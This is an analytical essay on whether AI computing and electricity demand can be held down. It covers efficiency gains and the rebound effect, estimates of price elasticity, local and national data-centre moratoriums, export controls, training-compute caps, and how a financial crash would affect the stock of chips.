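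The plateau in the United States ended as AI servers arrived. US data centres used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics. Berkeley Lab, the US government laboratory that made these estimates, attributes most of the growth since 2017 to AI servers. Its June 2026 update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), estimates use at 192 TWh in 2024 and projects 649 TWh in 2030.

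The researchers who found the plateau expected it to end. They calculated that the remaining efficiency gains could absorb one more doubling of computing demand after 2018. Tasoff (2020) reports in *The World's Data Plan* that Masanet thought those gains would last "several more years" and warned that electricity use could rise sharply later in the decade.

Efficiency is improving about as fast now as it did between 2010 and 2018. In that period, the number of instances each kilowatt-hour supported rose about 25% a year, and AI chips now gain about 30% a year in compute per watt. But demand is growing much faster now. The number of instances grew 26% a year from 2010 to 2018, so efficiency could nearly keep up, while AI compute has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year.

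### Which causes can work again

Operators can still use their servers more fully. Smith and colleagues assume that in 2030 AI servers used for training will run at 80% of their maximum computing capability, and those used for inference at 20%. Inference servers could in principle do several times as much work, but operators need spare capacity for busy hours, and users expect fast answers.

Using servers more fully does not necessarily reduce total electricity use. Smith and colleagues model a scenario in which inference servers run at 30% utilisation instead of 20%, so the same machines do 50% more work. US data-centre electricity use in 2030 is 21% higher in this scenario, partly because it also assumes that idle servers draw more power. Each task uses less electricity, but total use falls only if operators respond by buying fewer servers.

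AI already runs mainly in large, modern data centers with little overhead left to cut, so most of the savings from moving to large clouds have already been made. Chips will keep improving, but the largest new source of savings is better models and software, which contributed much less in the 2010s. Google reported that the energy used by a median text prompt in its Gemini app fell 33-fold in one year (*The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data*, 2026).

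### The rebound effect

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal use, because people would find so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Economists call the extra use that results from an efficiency gain the rebound effect. If it is larger than the original saving, total use rises, and economists call this outcome backfire or the Jevons paradox.

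The size of the effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, written here as ε. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor k, so each task needs 1/k as much compute, and suppose the price of a task also falls to 1/k. People then run k^ε times as many tasks. Total compute use changes by k^ε ÷ k, or:

change in resource use = k^(ε − 1)

For a tenfold gain in efficiency, the results are:

| Elasticity | Tasks run | Resource use |
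|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 0.32 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as many | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as much |

Demand can also grow for reasons unrelated to price, such as new users or new abilities. If this growth multiplies demand by G, an efficiency gain of k multiplies resource use by G × k^(ε − 1), where ε is the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 3.2-fold increase in demand from these other sources cancels the savings from a tenfold efficiency gain.

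The formula holds only if the price of a task falls by the same proportion as the resource it needs. Saving electricity alone does not meet this condition. If electricity were 10% of the cost of computing, using a tenth as much per task would cut the cost of each task by only 9%. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, people would run only about 15% more tasks, and total electricity use would fall by almost 90%. More efficient algorithms save chips as well as electricity, so they can lower the price much further and cause a much larger rebound.

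Companies may also change prices for reasons other than efficiency. In July 2026, OpenAI cut prices by about 80% for Luna, the cheapest version of GPT-5.6, and by 20% for the mid-range Terra, but left the price of Sol, the most powerful version, unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) links the cuts to competition, including from cheaper Chinese models. OpenAI's software improvements had lowered its serving costs by only 20%, according to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes.

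### How strongly demand responds to price

The most careful estimate comes from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often host the same open model at different prices, so Demirer and colleagues could compare their sales while holding model quality constant. When a host cut its price by 1%, its token sales rose by about 1.11%. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 1.5%.

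Demand across the whole market must respond less to price than this, because a host that cuts its price wins customers from others selling the same model, and OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts. Demirer and colleagues therefore think the Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run. They do not rule it out over longer periods, because companies need time to decide how to use AI.

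Use responded more strongly to a promotion in summer 2026. OpenRouter sold Terra and Luna at half price from 27 July to 14 August, and OpenAI's own price cuts raised the total discounts to 60% for Terra and 90% for Luna from 30 July. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 1.1-fold for Sol, which had no discount at the time. These figures imply elasticities of about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna.

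They are also too high for the market as a whole. About three-quarters of the market share that Terra and Luna gained came from other companies' models. Both models had launched less than three weeks before the promotion, so their use was probably rising anyway. But use of most rival models rose in absolute terms, so some of the extra demand may have been new.

Overall growth in usage is a poor guide to the price elasticity of demand. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimate that the price of AI of a given quality falls about 70% a year. Weekly usage on OpenRouter rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, or about 35-fold a year. If lower prices had caused all of this growth, the elasticity would be about 3. But usage also grew for reasons other than price, as new customers joined, models became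 capable of more, and developers built agents that use many tokens.

Estimates for ordinary cloud computing are lower. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud service in 2013 and more recent estimates of 0.63 to 0.94 and about 0.5. Demand may have become less responsive as the market matured, although the studies used different methods.

The history of computing suggests a higher elasticity in the long run. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the cost of computing fell more than a trillion-fold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then stopped rising as a share of the economy. An elasticity slightly above 1 is enough to produce a large rise in spending when prices fall this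 far. If spending rises a thousandfold while the price falls a trillion-fold, the elasticity is only 1.25, even if the price drop caused all of the growth in spending.

The evidence suggests a market-wide elasticity of perhaps 0.5 to 1 in the short run and around 1, or somewhat more, over several years. No study has directly measured the long-run figure for AI.

### DeepSeek and the shift to agents

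In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that performed almost as well as the best available and cost roughly a tenth of the usual amount to run. Many investors concluded that AI companies would need far fewer chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

But capital spending kept growing fast in 2025 and 2026. According to the IEA, major model providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) treats the episode as a case of the Jevons paradox, because cheaper tokens made it worthwhile to use AI for bulk document processing, real-time translation and continuous coding.

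The episode is strong evidence that a large efficiency gain at one company need not reduce the industry's spending. It is much weaker evidence about elasticity, because prices across the market did not fall tenfold. DeepSeek's share of tokens on OpenRouter peaked at 20%, and Demirer and colleagues found that prices of closed models rarely changed. Companies had also probably planned much of their 2025 spending before DeepSeek's release.

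Customers also used efficiency gains to buy better AI, switching to more capable models as these became available. The price of matching the original GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years. Yet the average price customers paid on OpenRouter in 2025 stayed near $1 per million input tokens and ranged from about $2 to $4 per million output tokens.

The switch to harder tasks has an even larger effect on energy. Suppose an agent task uses 1,000 times as much energy as a simple text query, which is within the IEA's range. If 1% of requests move from simple queries to agents, the average request uses about 11 times as much energy (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000), enough to cancel a tenfold gain in efficiency.

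Price elasticity only partly explains this growth. Agents became popular partly because they were cheaper to run and partly because models had become good enough to do the work. Forecasters who attribute all of the growth to price will overestimate the rebound from further efficiency gains, while those who ignore price will underestimate it.

### AI in a model of the energy system

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, examined the same question for the United States up to 2050. They added AI to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which simulates how energy use responds to incomes, prices and technology. Their central equation is:

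E(t) = S(t) × γ(t)

E is AI's electricity use in year t, S is the number of operations that AI systems perform, and γ is the energy intensity of compute. GCAM calculates S from economic growth and prices. In the main runs, a 1% rise in income increases demand for AI computing by 2.5%, and a 1% rise in the price of that computing reduces demand by 0.7%.

| Run | Electricity per operation | Result for US AI electricity |
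|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Constant | 420 TWh in 2030, 830 TWh in 2050 |
| Slow | Efficiency rises 2.8-fold per decade | Somewhat below the baseline |
| Rapid | Efficiency doubles every 2.34 years until 2035 | Implausibly low |
| Price elasticity of 0.2 to 1.2 | Constant | Within 5% of the baseline |
| Income elasticity of 3.5 | Constant | About 150% above the baseline by mid-century |

Kim and colleagues conclude that demand responds weakly to price and strongly to income. If efficiency improves rapidly, electricity use rises again only once the gains level off, unless demand responds very strongly to income. Growth in demand outweighs the efficiency gains sooner when they are slow.

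The small effect of price doesn't show that the rebound is small, because Kim and colleagues held efficiency constant when they varied the price elasticity. Users therefore never saw prices fall because of efficiency gains. The researchers based their main price elasticity on earlier research, including studies of internet services and Bitcoin. That elasticity is below 1, so backfire is impossible in the Rapid and Slow runs. By the rebound formula, a 20-fold efficiency gain at an elasticity of 0.7 would reduce resource use by about 60% if the price also fell 20-fold.

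A bigger problem is that AI grows very slowly in the model. Efficiency is constant in the baseline, so compute grows at the same rate as electricity use, which roughly doubles between 2030 and 2050. That is only about 3.5% a year. At that pace, even the Slow run's efficiency gain of about 11% a year would reduce electricity use. The model is a useful guide to what might happen once AI grows not much faster than the economy, but it does not show that efficiency can offset growth of 2.5-fold a year.

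### When efficiency would be enough

How much faster would efficiency have to improve to stop growth? Suppose that each year algorithms cut the compute a task needs by a factor a, a dollar buys h times as much compute, and a watt supports w times as much. If the price of a task falls by a × h, the growth factors are:

- compute: G × a^(ε − 1) × h^ε
- spending: growth in compute ÷ h
- electricity: growth in compute ÷ w

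If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, h is 1.4 and w is 1.3, then spending grows 1.8-fold and electricity use 1.9-fold. The table shows how many times larger the yearly gain from algorithms would have to be to stop each kind of growth, if nothing else changed.

| Elasticity | To flatten spending | To flatten electricity use | To flatten compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 3.7 times | 6.3 times |
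| 0.8 | 18 times | 26 times | 98 times |
| 1 or more | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

If algorithms now become three times as efficient each year, that rate would have to rise to about 11 times a year to flatten electricity use at an elasticity of 0.5, and to about 79 times at 0.8. At an elasticity above 1, better algorithms would make electricity use grow faster.

More efficient chips would limit electricity use more reliably, because saving electricity barely lowers the price of AI. But to keep electricity use flat, compute per watt would have to improve 2.5-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold. Compute would still grow 2.5-fold a year, and could grow faster if electricity had been limiting construction.

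Slower growth in demand is a more plausible route to a plateau. At any elasticity, electricity use stops growing if the growth factor for demand from causes other than price falls by almost half (is divided by 1.9). The best argument for a plateau is that much of today's growth comes from people and companies adopting AI for the first time, and the number of users cannot triple every year for long. Many customers also do without the best models. At the end of 2025, 90% of tokens on OpenRouter came from models clearly less capable than the leader, and customers chose some of the weakest for translation. If falling prices were the only thing raising demand and the elasticity were 0.5, a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, together with better chips, would cut electricity use almost in half each year.

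Those who expect a strong rebound argue that AI agents do not need a person's attention for every task, so demand for them could keep growing long after everyone who wants a chatbot has one. This is especially likely if agents can do work that companies now pay people to do. Better algorithms also make more tasks cheap enough to automate, so new uses may appear as fast as old ones stop growing.

Competition adds to this, because a developer that uses better algorithms to cut its training budget risks falling behind rivals that use them to build better models. Zhang and colleagues find that a leading model loses half its share of OpenRouter revenue within 12 weeks, and that newer models from other companies take about four-fifths of what it loses. OpenRouter's customers can switch more easily than most, but the pressure to keep improving is probably similar elsewhere. Developers are therefore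 likely to put most of their training savings into more ambitious models.

Efficiency gains are also unlikely to leave chips idle while compute is scarce. Tunguz (2026), in *There's not enough AI*, cites Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that even $220 billion of spending in 2026 would not give the company enough capacity. If better software frees some chips, customers already waiting for capacity can use them, even if prices don't fall.

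The evidence better supports a strong rebound than a plateau for the next few years. Short-run elasticities are probably below 1, which is the main evidence against a strong rebound, but growth from other causes has been far too fast for efficiency gains to offset. The case for a plateau becomes stronger once adoption slows, and is stronger for electricity and spending than for compute.

Efficiency could also flatten spending temporarily. Suppose a breakthrough makes AI ten times as efficient, and the elasticity is 0.5 at first but rises to 1.2 as companies find new uses. Compute needs would fall to about a third of their original level, then rise to about 1.6 times it. Orders for new chips would probably fall first, because owners would keep running the chips they had already paid for. The pause would last longer if customers were slow to find new uses or if few were already waiting for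 capacity.

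## Could regulation hold growth down?

By early November 2026, more than 300 local pauses on new data centres were in force in the United States. But a rule that blocks one data centre may only delay it or move it to another county. How much regulation slows growth depends largely on what each rule restricts.

| Kind of rule | What it acts on | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Local pauses and bans | Land and building permits | Delays projects and moves them |
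| Grid-connection freezes | Power capacity | Delay, often for years |
| Tariffs and grid charges | Cost of power | Adds cost and removes speculative projects |
| Export controls on chips | Who can buy chips | Moves compute between countries |
| Training thresholds | Developers of large models | Adds cost |
| Proposed training caps | Size of training runs | Would stop growth in training compute, if enforced |
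| International agreements | Compute worldwide | None yet, since no treaty limits it |

### The American backlash

A moratorium is a temporary ban on new projects, usually to give officials time to write permanent rules. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) reports that a University of Virginia research group counted more than 300 local moratoriums in 45 states. Local governments passed 73 in June, 66 in July and 57 in August, more than in the first five months of the year combined. The group found only 28 for September.

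The most common length is one year, but local governments have already extended at least 25 of the moratoriums. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to June 2027 a few days after the midterm elections (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Memphis, home to Colossus 2, passed a 135-day pause after an 18-month one failed in a tied vote. A few places have adopted much longer bans. Independence County, Arkansas, has barred data centres through 2031 because its water supply is limited, although nobody had proposed building one there (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*).

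Voters have been even more hostile to data centres than officials have. By 13 November, they had decided 47 ballot measures on data centres in 2026, and 46 of the results limited development (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). They approved 33 of 34 proposed restrictions and rejected all 13 measures that would have helped developers. In polling by the news site Heatmap, 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data centre near their home, up from 42% a year earlier.

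State governments have also become less supportive of data centres. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found that only 11% of recent bills on data centres offered new or larger incentives, compared with 32% in an earlier set. In July, New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium, which pauses state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centres for up to one year, according to the governor's announcement (WebWire, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*). The moratorium halted about $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026).

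These 300 moratoriums cover less than 1% of the country's nearly 39,000 counties, cities and townships. That share understates their effect, because developers need sites with land, water and strong power lines nearby, and few places have all three. When moratoriums push developers elsewhere, they also provoke new restrictions. Superior, Wisconsin, paused data centres after Google proposed one in a neighbouring town, and Harpersville, Alabama, did so after developers approached its neighbours.

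### How much capacity has it stopped?

Estimates of the investment affected differ by a factor of two, even for the same quarter.

| Source | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | First quarter | 75 projects blocked or delayed | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Second quarter | 45 projects blocked or delayed | $68 billion |
| Relae | Third quarter | 16 projects cancelled | $64 billion |
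| Heatmap | Third quarter | Cancelled projects | $130 billion |
| Heatmap | January to September | Cancelled projects | $260 billion |

The first-quarter figure comes from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and the second-quarter one from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*. The figures from Relae, which also tracks cancellations, come from McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 projects in Relae's count and ruled out four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five.

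Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the largest estimate of cancelled investment. Heatmap thinks the true total is higher than $260 billion, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. It also finds that developers cancelled about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026, and that roughly $1 trillion of investment now faces such opposition.

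To convert these sums to gigawatts, we have to guess what they include. The five buildings behind Anthropic's financing deal cost about $10.6 billion per gigawatt, and its chips cost up to about another $34.5 billion per gigawatt. The announced $260 billion would have paid for about 6 GW if it covers both buildings and chips, or about 25 GW if it covers only buildings. Goldman Sachs expects companies to install 35 GW of AI data centres worldwide in 2027, so the cancellations could matter.

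The loss to actual growth is probably much smaller. Developers often propose several sites when they intend to build on one, and projects are most likely to fail early, before anyone has ordered chips. A cancelled project may also reappear elsewhere under another name, in which case these counts include the loss but not the replacement.

### What the new federal law changes

On 3 December, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which limits the scope and length of federal environmental reviews and restricts lawsuits over permits. It also protects existing permits and gives the federal government more power to approve certain large transmission lines, according to *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (Geman, 2026).

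The law should help most with power, because faster approval of power plants, pipelines and transmission lines would ease the shortage of electricity for data centres. However, a line approved in 2027 is unlikely to carry power before the 2030s. Federal approval may also reduce a state's ability to block certain large lines.

The law does much less about local opposition. Data centres typically need no federal permit, as Hunter points out, so state and local governments still control most decisions about where companies can build them. A county moratorium therefore remains in force, and so does New York's moratorium, because it applies to state permits.

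Data centres must also pay for the grid upgrades they need. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the measure has both benefits and drawbacks for the industry. The charges could help developers, because higher electricity bills are one of the main reasons residents give for opposing data centres. Federal agencies still have to work out how to apply the law, and Geman expects new lobbying over what data centres must pay.

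### Grid freezes and tariffs

A freeze on grid connections can affect far more capacity than a local building ban. In August, Texas governor Greg Abbott told regulators and the state's main grid operator to stop approving connections for data centres until they completed an audit (Webb, 2026, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*). The audit covers up to 300 projects, mostly data centres (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). The pause was still holding up projects in early October.

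Companies had asked to connect an estimated 474 GW in Texas (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is about 40% of all generating capacity in the United States, and nearly 16 times what all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need at full power. Companies could build at most a small part of it this decade. The audit may therefore remove hundreds of gigawatts from the queue but barely change what gets built, or even speed up serious projects by clearing out the others.

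Ohio shows how large the speculative share of power requests can be. AEP Ohio, a utility, stopped signing agreements with new data centres around Columbus in 2023. It resumed in 2025 under a tariff that makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Counting the missing 17 GW as lost growth would badly overestimate the tariff's effect.

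Charges like these rarely stop a serious project, because developers spend far less on power than on chips. The charges matter more to neoclouds, which already struggle to borrow, than to hyperscalers.

### Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of their demands on its limited land and electricity. It announced the end of the pause in January 2022, but did not award new capacity until July 2023, when it split about 80 MW among four bids. In 2024 the government promised at least another 300 MW. The country had about 1.4 GW of data centre capacity by then, partly because companies had finished projects approved before the pause.

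Much of the new building went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Johor had only about 10 MW of data centres in 2021. By 2025 it had several hundred megawatts in operation and more than a gigawatt more under construction or committed. The pause slowed growth in Singapore, but capacity in the wider region grew rapidly. The pause was one cause of Johor's growth, along with cheap land and power and demand from Chinese companies that wanted to rent Nvidia chips outside China.

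Ireland's grid operator indicated in early 2022 that, because of limits on the grid, it was unlikely to connect any new data centres in the Dublin area before 2028. Existing sites could still use more power, up to the amount they had already reserved. Annual growth in electricity use by Irish data centres slowed from 31% in 2022 to 20% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, when they used 22% of the country's metered electricity. In December 2025 the regulator set terms for new connections that require large data centres to provide generation or storage to match their demand.

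In July 2019, Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped new data centres for one year. Amsterdam then allowed about 670 MW of further growth by 2030, in designated areas only. In 2022 the national government paused the largest data centres for nine months, then restricted them to two areas in the north. Amsterdam later decided to allow no new data centres until at least 2030. Dutch data centres more than doubled their electricity use between 2017 and 2021, despite the first pause.

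These cases suggest that restrictions can last well beyond an official one-year pause. Singapore went about four years without approving new capacity, Dublin's freeze lasted about as long, and Amsterdam is still restricting growth seven years after its first pause. They also show that a pause takes time to affect capacity because companies keep finishing projects that were already approved.

Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands are weaker evidence about displacement from the United States, because they are small and demand could move to neighbours with spare land and power. Demand that leaves an American county can usually do the same, but if the whole country closed to it, few places could absorb tens of gigawatts.

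### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. The controls on finished chips mostly change who owns the chips. While memory is scarce, Nvidia can sell almost every advanced chip it makes, so a chip a Chinese company cannot buy goes to another buyer. These controls could reduce world sales if the shortage ended and Nvidia had more chips than other buyers wanted.

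Controls on equipment and memory have a stronger effect on the total. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and since December 2024 the United States has also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China. Without these controls, Huawei could probably make more and better AI chips, adding to the world's supply. The effect on world growth has probably been modest so far. In a 2025 Epoch AI dataset of AI supercomputers, China had about 15% of the computing performance and the United States about three-quarters.

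In January 2025 the Biden administration announced an export rule that came closer to a general cap, limiting the number of advanced chips that most countries could import. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. In December 2025 President Trump also said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, so forecasters should not assume export controls will only get tighter.

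Export controls can still make other restrictions more effective. If the United States blocked data centres at home and also banned export of the chips, much less of the blocked capacity could be built abroad.

### Thresholds are not caps

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may then train another model with ten times as much compute under the same duties.

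Developers have kept crossing the threshold. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 50 times that amount. California's 2025 law on frontier AI works similarly, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. These laws add costs for testing and paperwork, but those costs are small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars spent on a training run, so the laws do not limit compute.

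Several groups have proposed actual limits. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Leading developers did not pause. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, proposed caps of 10²⁷ FLOP on training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running one.

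The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, wants a much lower limit. A 2025 draft treaty by its researchers would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 used. It would also place any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s under international monitoring. At 30% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take more than three years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cluster small enough to avoid monitoring could hardly exceed the limit.

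A cap on training would not necessarily stop the total stock of compute from growing. Colossus 2 could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 12 days at 30% of peak speed, then serve users for the rest of the year. Under Aguirre's cap, companies could keep buying chips to run more copies of permitted models. Growth in the stock would slow only if inference needed fewer chips than developers had planned to use for training, or if investors lost interest because models could no longer improve through larger training runs.

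### What a worldwide cap would need

A cap in one country would push large training runs abroad unless that country also controlled the chips. A worldwide cap would need both the United States and China, which together have most of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. For the cap to hold, other countries would have to join or be unable to get enough chips to exceed it.

Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are. This is feasible for new chips because TSMC makes most of the leading processors and three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. Chips already sold are harder to trace, and some owners would not report them willingly. Satellites can find a gigawatt data center, but not a few hundred chips in an ordinary server room.

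The rule would have to count all the compute used to improve a model. If it covered only the initial training run, developers could use more compute for later training or for generating data with other models. They could also split a run between sites, so inspectors would need to add up the compute used at each site.

A fixed cap would also limit capabilities less over time. If training algorithms become 2.1 to 2.8 times as efficient each year, then after two to three years 10²⁵ FLOP will achieve what 10²⁶ FLOP does now. The cap would still keep training compute level, but to limit capabilities too, governments would have to keep lowering it or restrict research into better algorithms.

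None of these conditions holds today. The Trump administration has told federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, and countries that fear falling behind have little reason to accept a limit alone. A worldwide cap before 2030 is therefore unlikely without a major change, such as an AI disaster that frightened both governments. A national moratorium on data centres would need only one government to act. Some leading House Democrats called for a moratorium in November, the Alabama Reflector reported, but even if Congress passed it, the president could veto it.

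### Putting regulation into a scenario

A forecaster can reduce most of these rules to three numbers: the share of planned capacity affected (s), the fraction of it that moves elsewhere (m) and the delay to the rest (d). If a company that moves opens its new site on time, the capacity held back in a given year is:

planned capacity × s × (1 − m)

This capacity returns d years later, unless the developer gives up. The formula suits rules on buildings and power. Training thresholds can be modeled as a small increase in cost, but a training cap needs a separate limit on the largest run.

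Goldman forecasts 35 GW in 2027 and 57 GW in 2028, including about 22 GW that companies have not started building. Suppose the plan for 2029 is 80 GW, all from projects not yet started. In Goldman's estimate for 2026, the United States receives about 57% of AI investment, so it might have the same share of new capacity.

Suppose local pauses affect a third of unstarted US capacity, and half of the affected capacity moves while the rest arrives a year late. The one-third share is a judgment. Heatmap's cancellations total about $350 billion a year, or 60% of the $581 billion that Goldman expects companies to invest in the United States in 2026, but many of those projects would never have gone ahead. In 2028, local pauses would affect 22 × 0.57 ÷ 3, or about 4 GW, and delay 2 GW of it. In 2029, they would delay about 8 GW, while the 2 GW delayed from 2028 would arrive.

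Suppose the United States bans all new data centres from early 2027 but lets companies finish those under construction. A quarter of the affected capacity moves abroad, and the rest is at least two years late. The ban would hold back about 9 GW in 2028 and 34 GW in 2029.

| Year | Planned additions (GW) | With local pauses (GW) | With a national ban (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
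| 2028 | 57 | 55 | 48 |
| 2029 | 80 | 74 | 46 |

Local pauses barely change growth. Under the national ban, annual additions of power capacity level off in 2029, but if compute per watt rises 30% a year, the compute added that year would still be about 25% more than the year before. Total compute and electricity use would also keep growing.

Restrictions that hold back the same share of capacity every year reduce total capacity but do not keep growth down. To keep additions at 35 GW a year, regulation would have to hold back 39% of planned capacity in 2028 and 56% in 2029, assuming none of the delayed projects are built later. Local opposition could hold back that much only if it kept spreading faster than the industry's plans grew, but the number of new moratoriums each month was already falling by September.

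The result depends most on how much capacity can move. If half of the affected capacity moved abroad under the national ban, additions in 2029 would be 57 GW instead of 46. Goldman's December forecast may already reflect some of the year's cancellations, so subtracting all of them could count some twice.

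## What would a financial crash, recession or supply shock do?

A financial crash could cut AI investment in every country at once, which no current regulation can do. A supply shock such as a war over Taiwan would instead stop chips from arriving, however much buyers were willing to spend.

### How a crash reaches compute

Neoclouds and loss-making AI developers, which depend on outside money, would stop buying first. Hyperscalers can fund more of their spending from their other businesses, but they also respond to their share prices. Meta's shares lost about 64% of their value in 2022, partly because investors thought it was spending too much. It had planned capital spending of $34 billion to $39 billion for 2023 but spent about $28 billion, 12% less than the year before, and then spent a record amount in 2024. A recession would put more pressure on hyperscalers' spending by reducing their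 income from advertising and cloud services.

Higher interest rates matter less for chips than for longer-lived assets. Repaying a five-year loan at 6% costs 23.7 cents a year for each dollar borrowed. At 9% it costs 25.7 cents, or 8% more. The same rise would increase payments on a 30-year loan by 34%. Being unable to borrow at all is a bigger danger for chip buyers.

Companies usually finish what they are building, since they cannot recover the money already spent. This tendency protects AI data centres less than it protected railways, because most of a data centre's cost comes late. The costs in Anthropic's financing deals suggest that a company with a finished building but no chips in it has spent only about a quarter of the total. It can save the rest if its contracts let it cancel the chip orders.

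Installed chips would mostly keep running. An H100 and its supporting equipment draw about 1,700 watts, which costs around 14 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the price could fall 90% and still cover the electricity, though not the staff, repairs and debt. If the owner goes bankrupt, a new owner can buy the chips cheaply and charge less. Global Crossing, which owned a worldwide fibre network, went bankrupt in 2002 with $22 billion of assets on its books. A Singaporean company bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million, and the network kept carrying traffic.

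### Why the stock can keep growing

This example keeps the four-year chip life of the earlier one, but instead of staying flat, spending falls by half over three years, roughly as US telecom spending did after 2000.

| Year | Spending | Additions | Stock | Power draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 97 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 70 | 164 | 139 |
| 2 | 60 | 61 | 215 | 156 |
| 3 | 50 | 66 | 257 | 155 |
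| 4 | 50 | 86 | 283 | 129 |

Additions stop growing for about three years, but the stock still grows 2.6-fold in that time because few old chips are due to be retired. Electricity use peaks in year 2 and then falls.

In a harsher scenario, a sudden crash would cut spending by 75% in the first year and spending would stay at that level. Additions would immediately drop by two-thirds, from 60 units to about 20. The stock would still grow 16% that year and would not shrink until year 4, when the large batch from year 0 retired. By then power draw would be about half its starting level. Owners short of money would probably run old chips for longer, which would delay the declines in both the stock and power draw. Electricity use could fall sooner if owners lost customers and chips sat idle.

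### How exposed the industry is

The industry relies on debt much more than it did two years ago. Hyperscalers' share of new investment-grade bonds, the safer kind of company debt, has risen from less than 1% to 10%, according to *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026), by the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

Many AI companies also depend on each other. In a circular deal, a chipmaker or cloud company invests in an AI developer, which promises to buy the investor's chips or computing power. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) reviewed 14 such deals for the IMF in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*. They found about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, given in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If a developer cannot keep its promise, its supplier loses both expected sales and the value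 of its investment. Guarantees, such as Broadcom's for Anthropic's chip debt, spread losses in a similar way.

The *Annual Economic Report 2026* from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, describes other weak points. Hyperscalers increasingly lease data centres from outside companies on long contracts with exit clauses, so they could leave the landlords with the debt. Construction contractors have comparatively weak finances, and if many failed, the industry would find it harder to start building again.

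The BIS report adds that direct-lending funds, which lend to companies without going through banks, have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. Some of these funds were under strain by spring. Blackstone, KKR and other managers had limited how much investors could withdraw, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*.

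Credit conditions worsened again in October. Chip shares and CoreWeave's bonds fell, and two Australian data-centre companies postponed selling shares to the public, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Energy prices and public debt have pushed up government bond yields, which makes all borrowing more expensive. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that governments and central banks have much less room to support the economy than in past crises.

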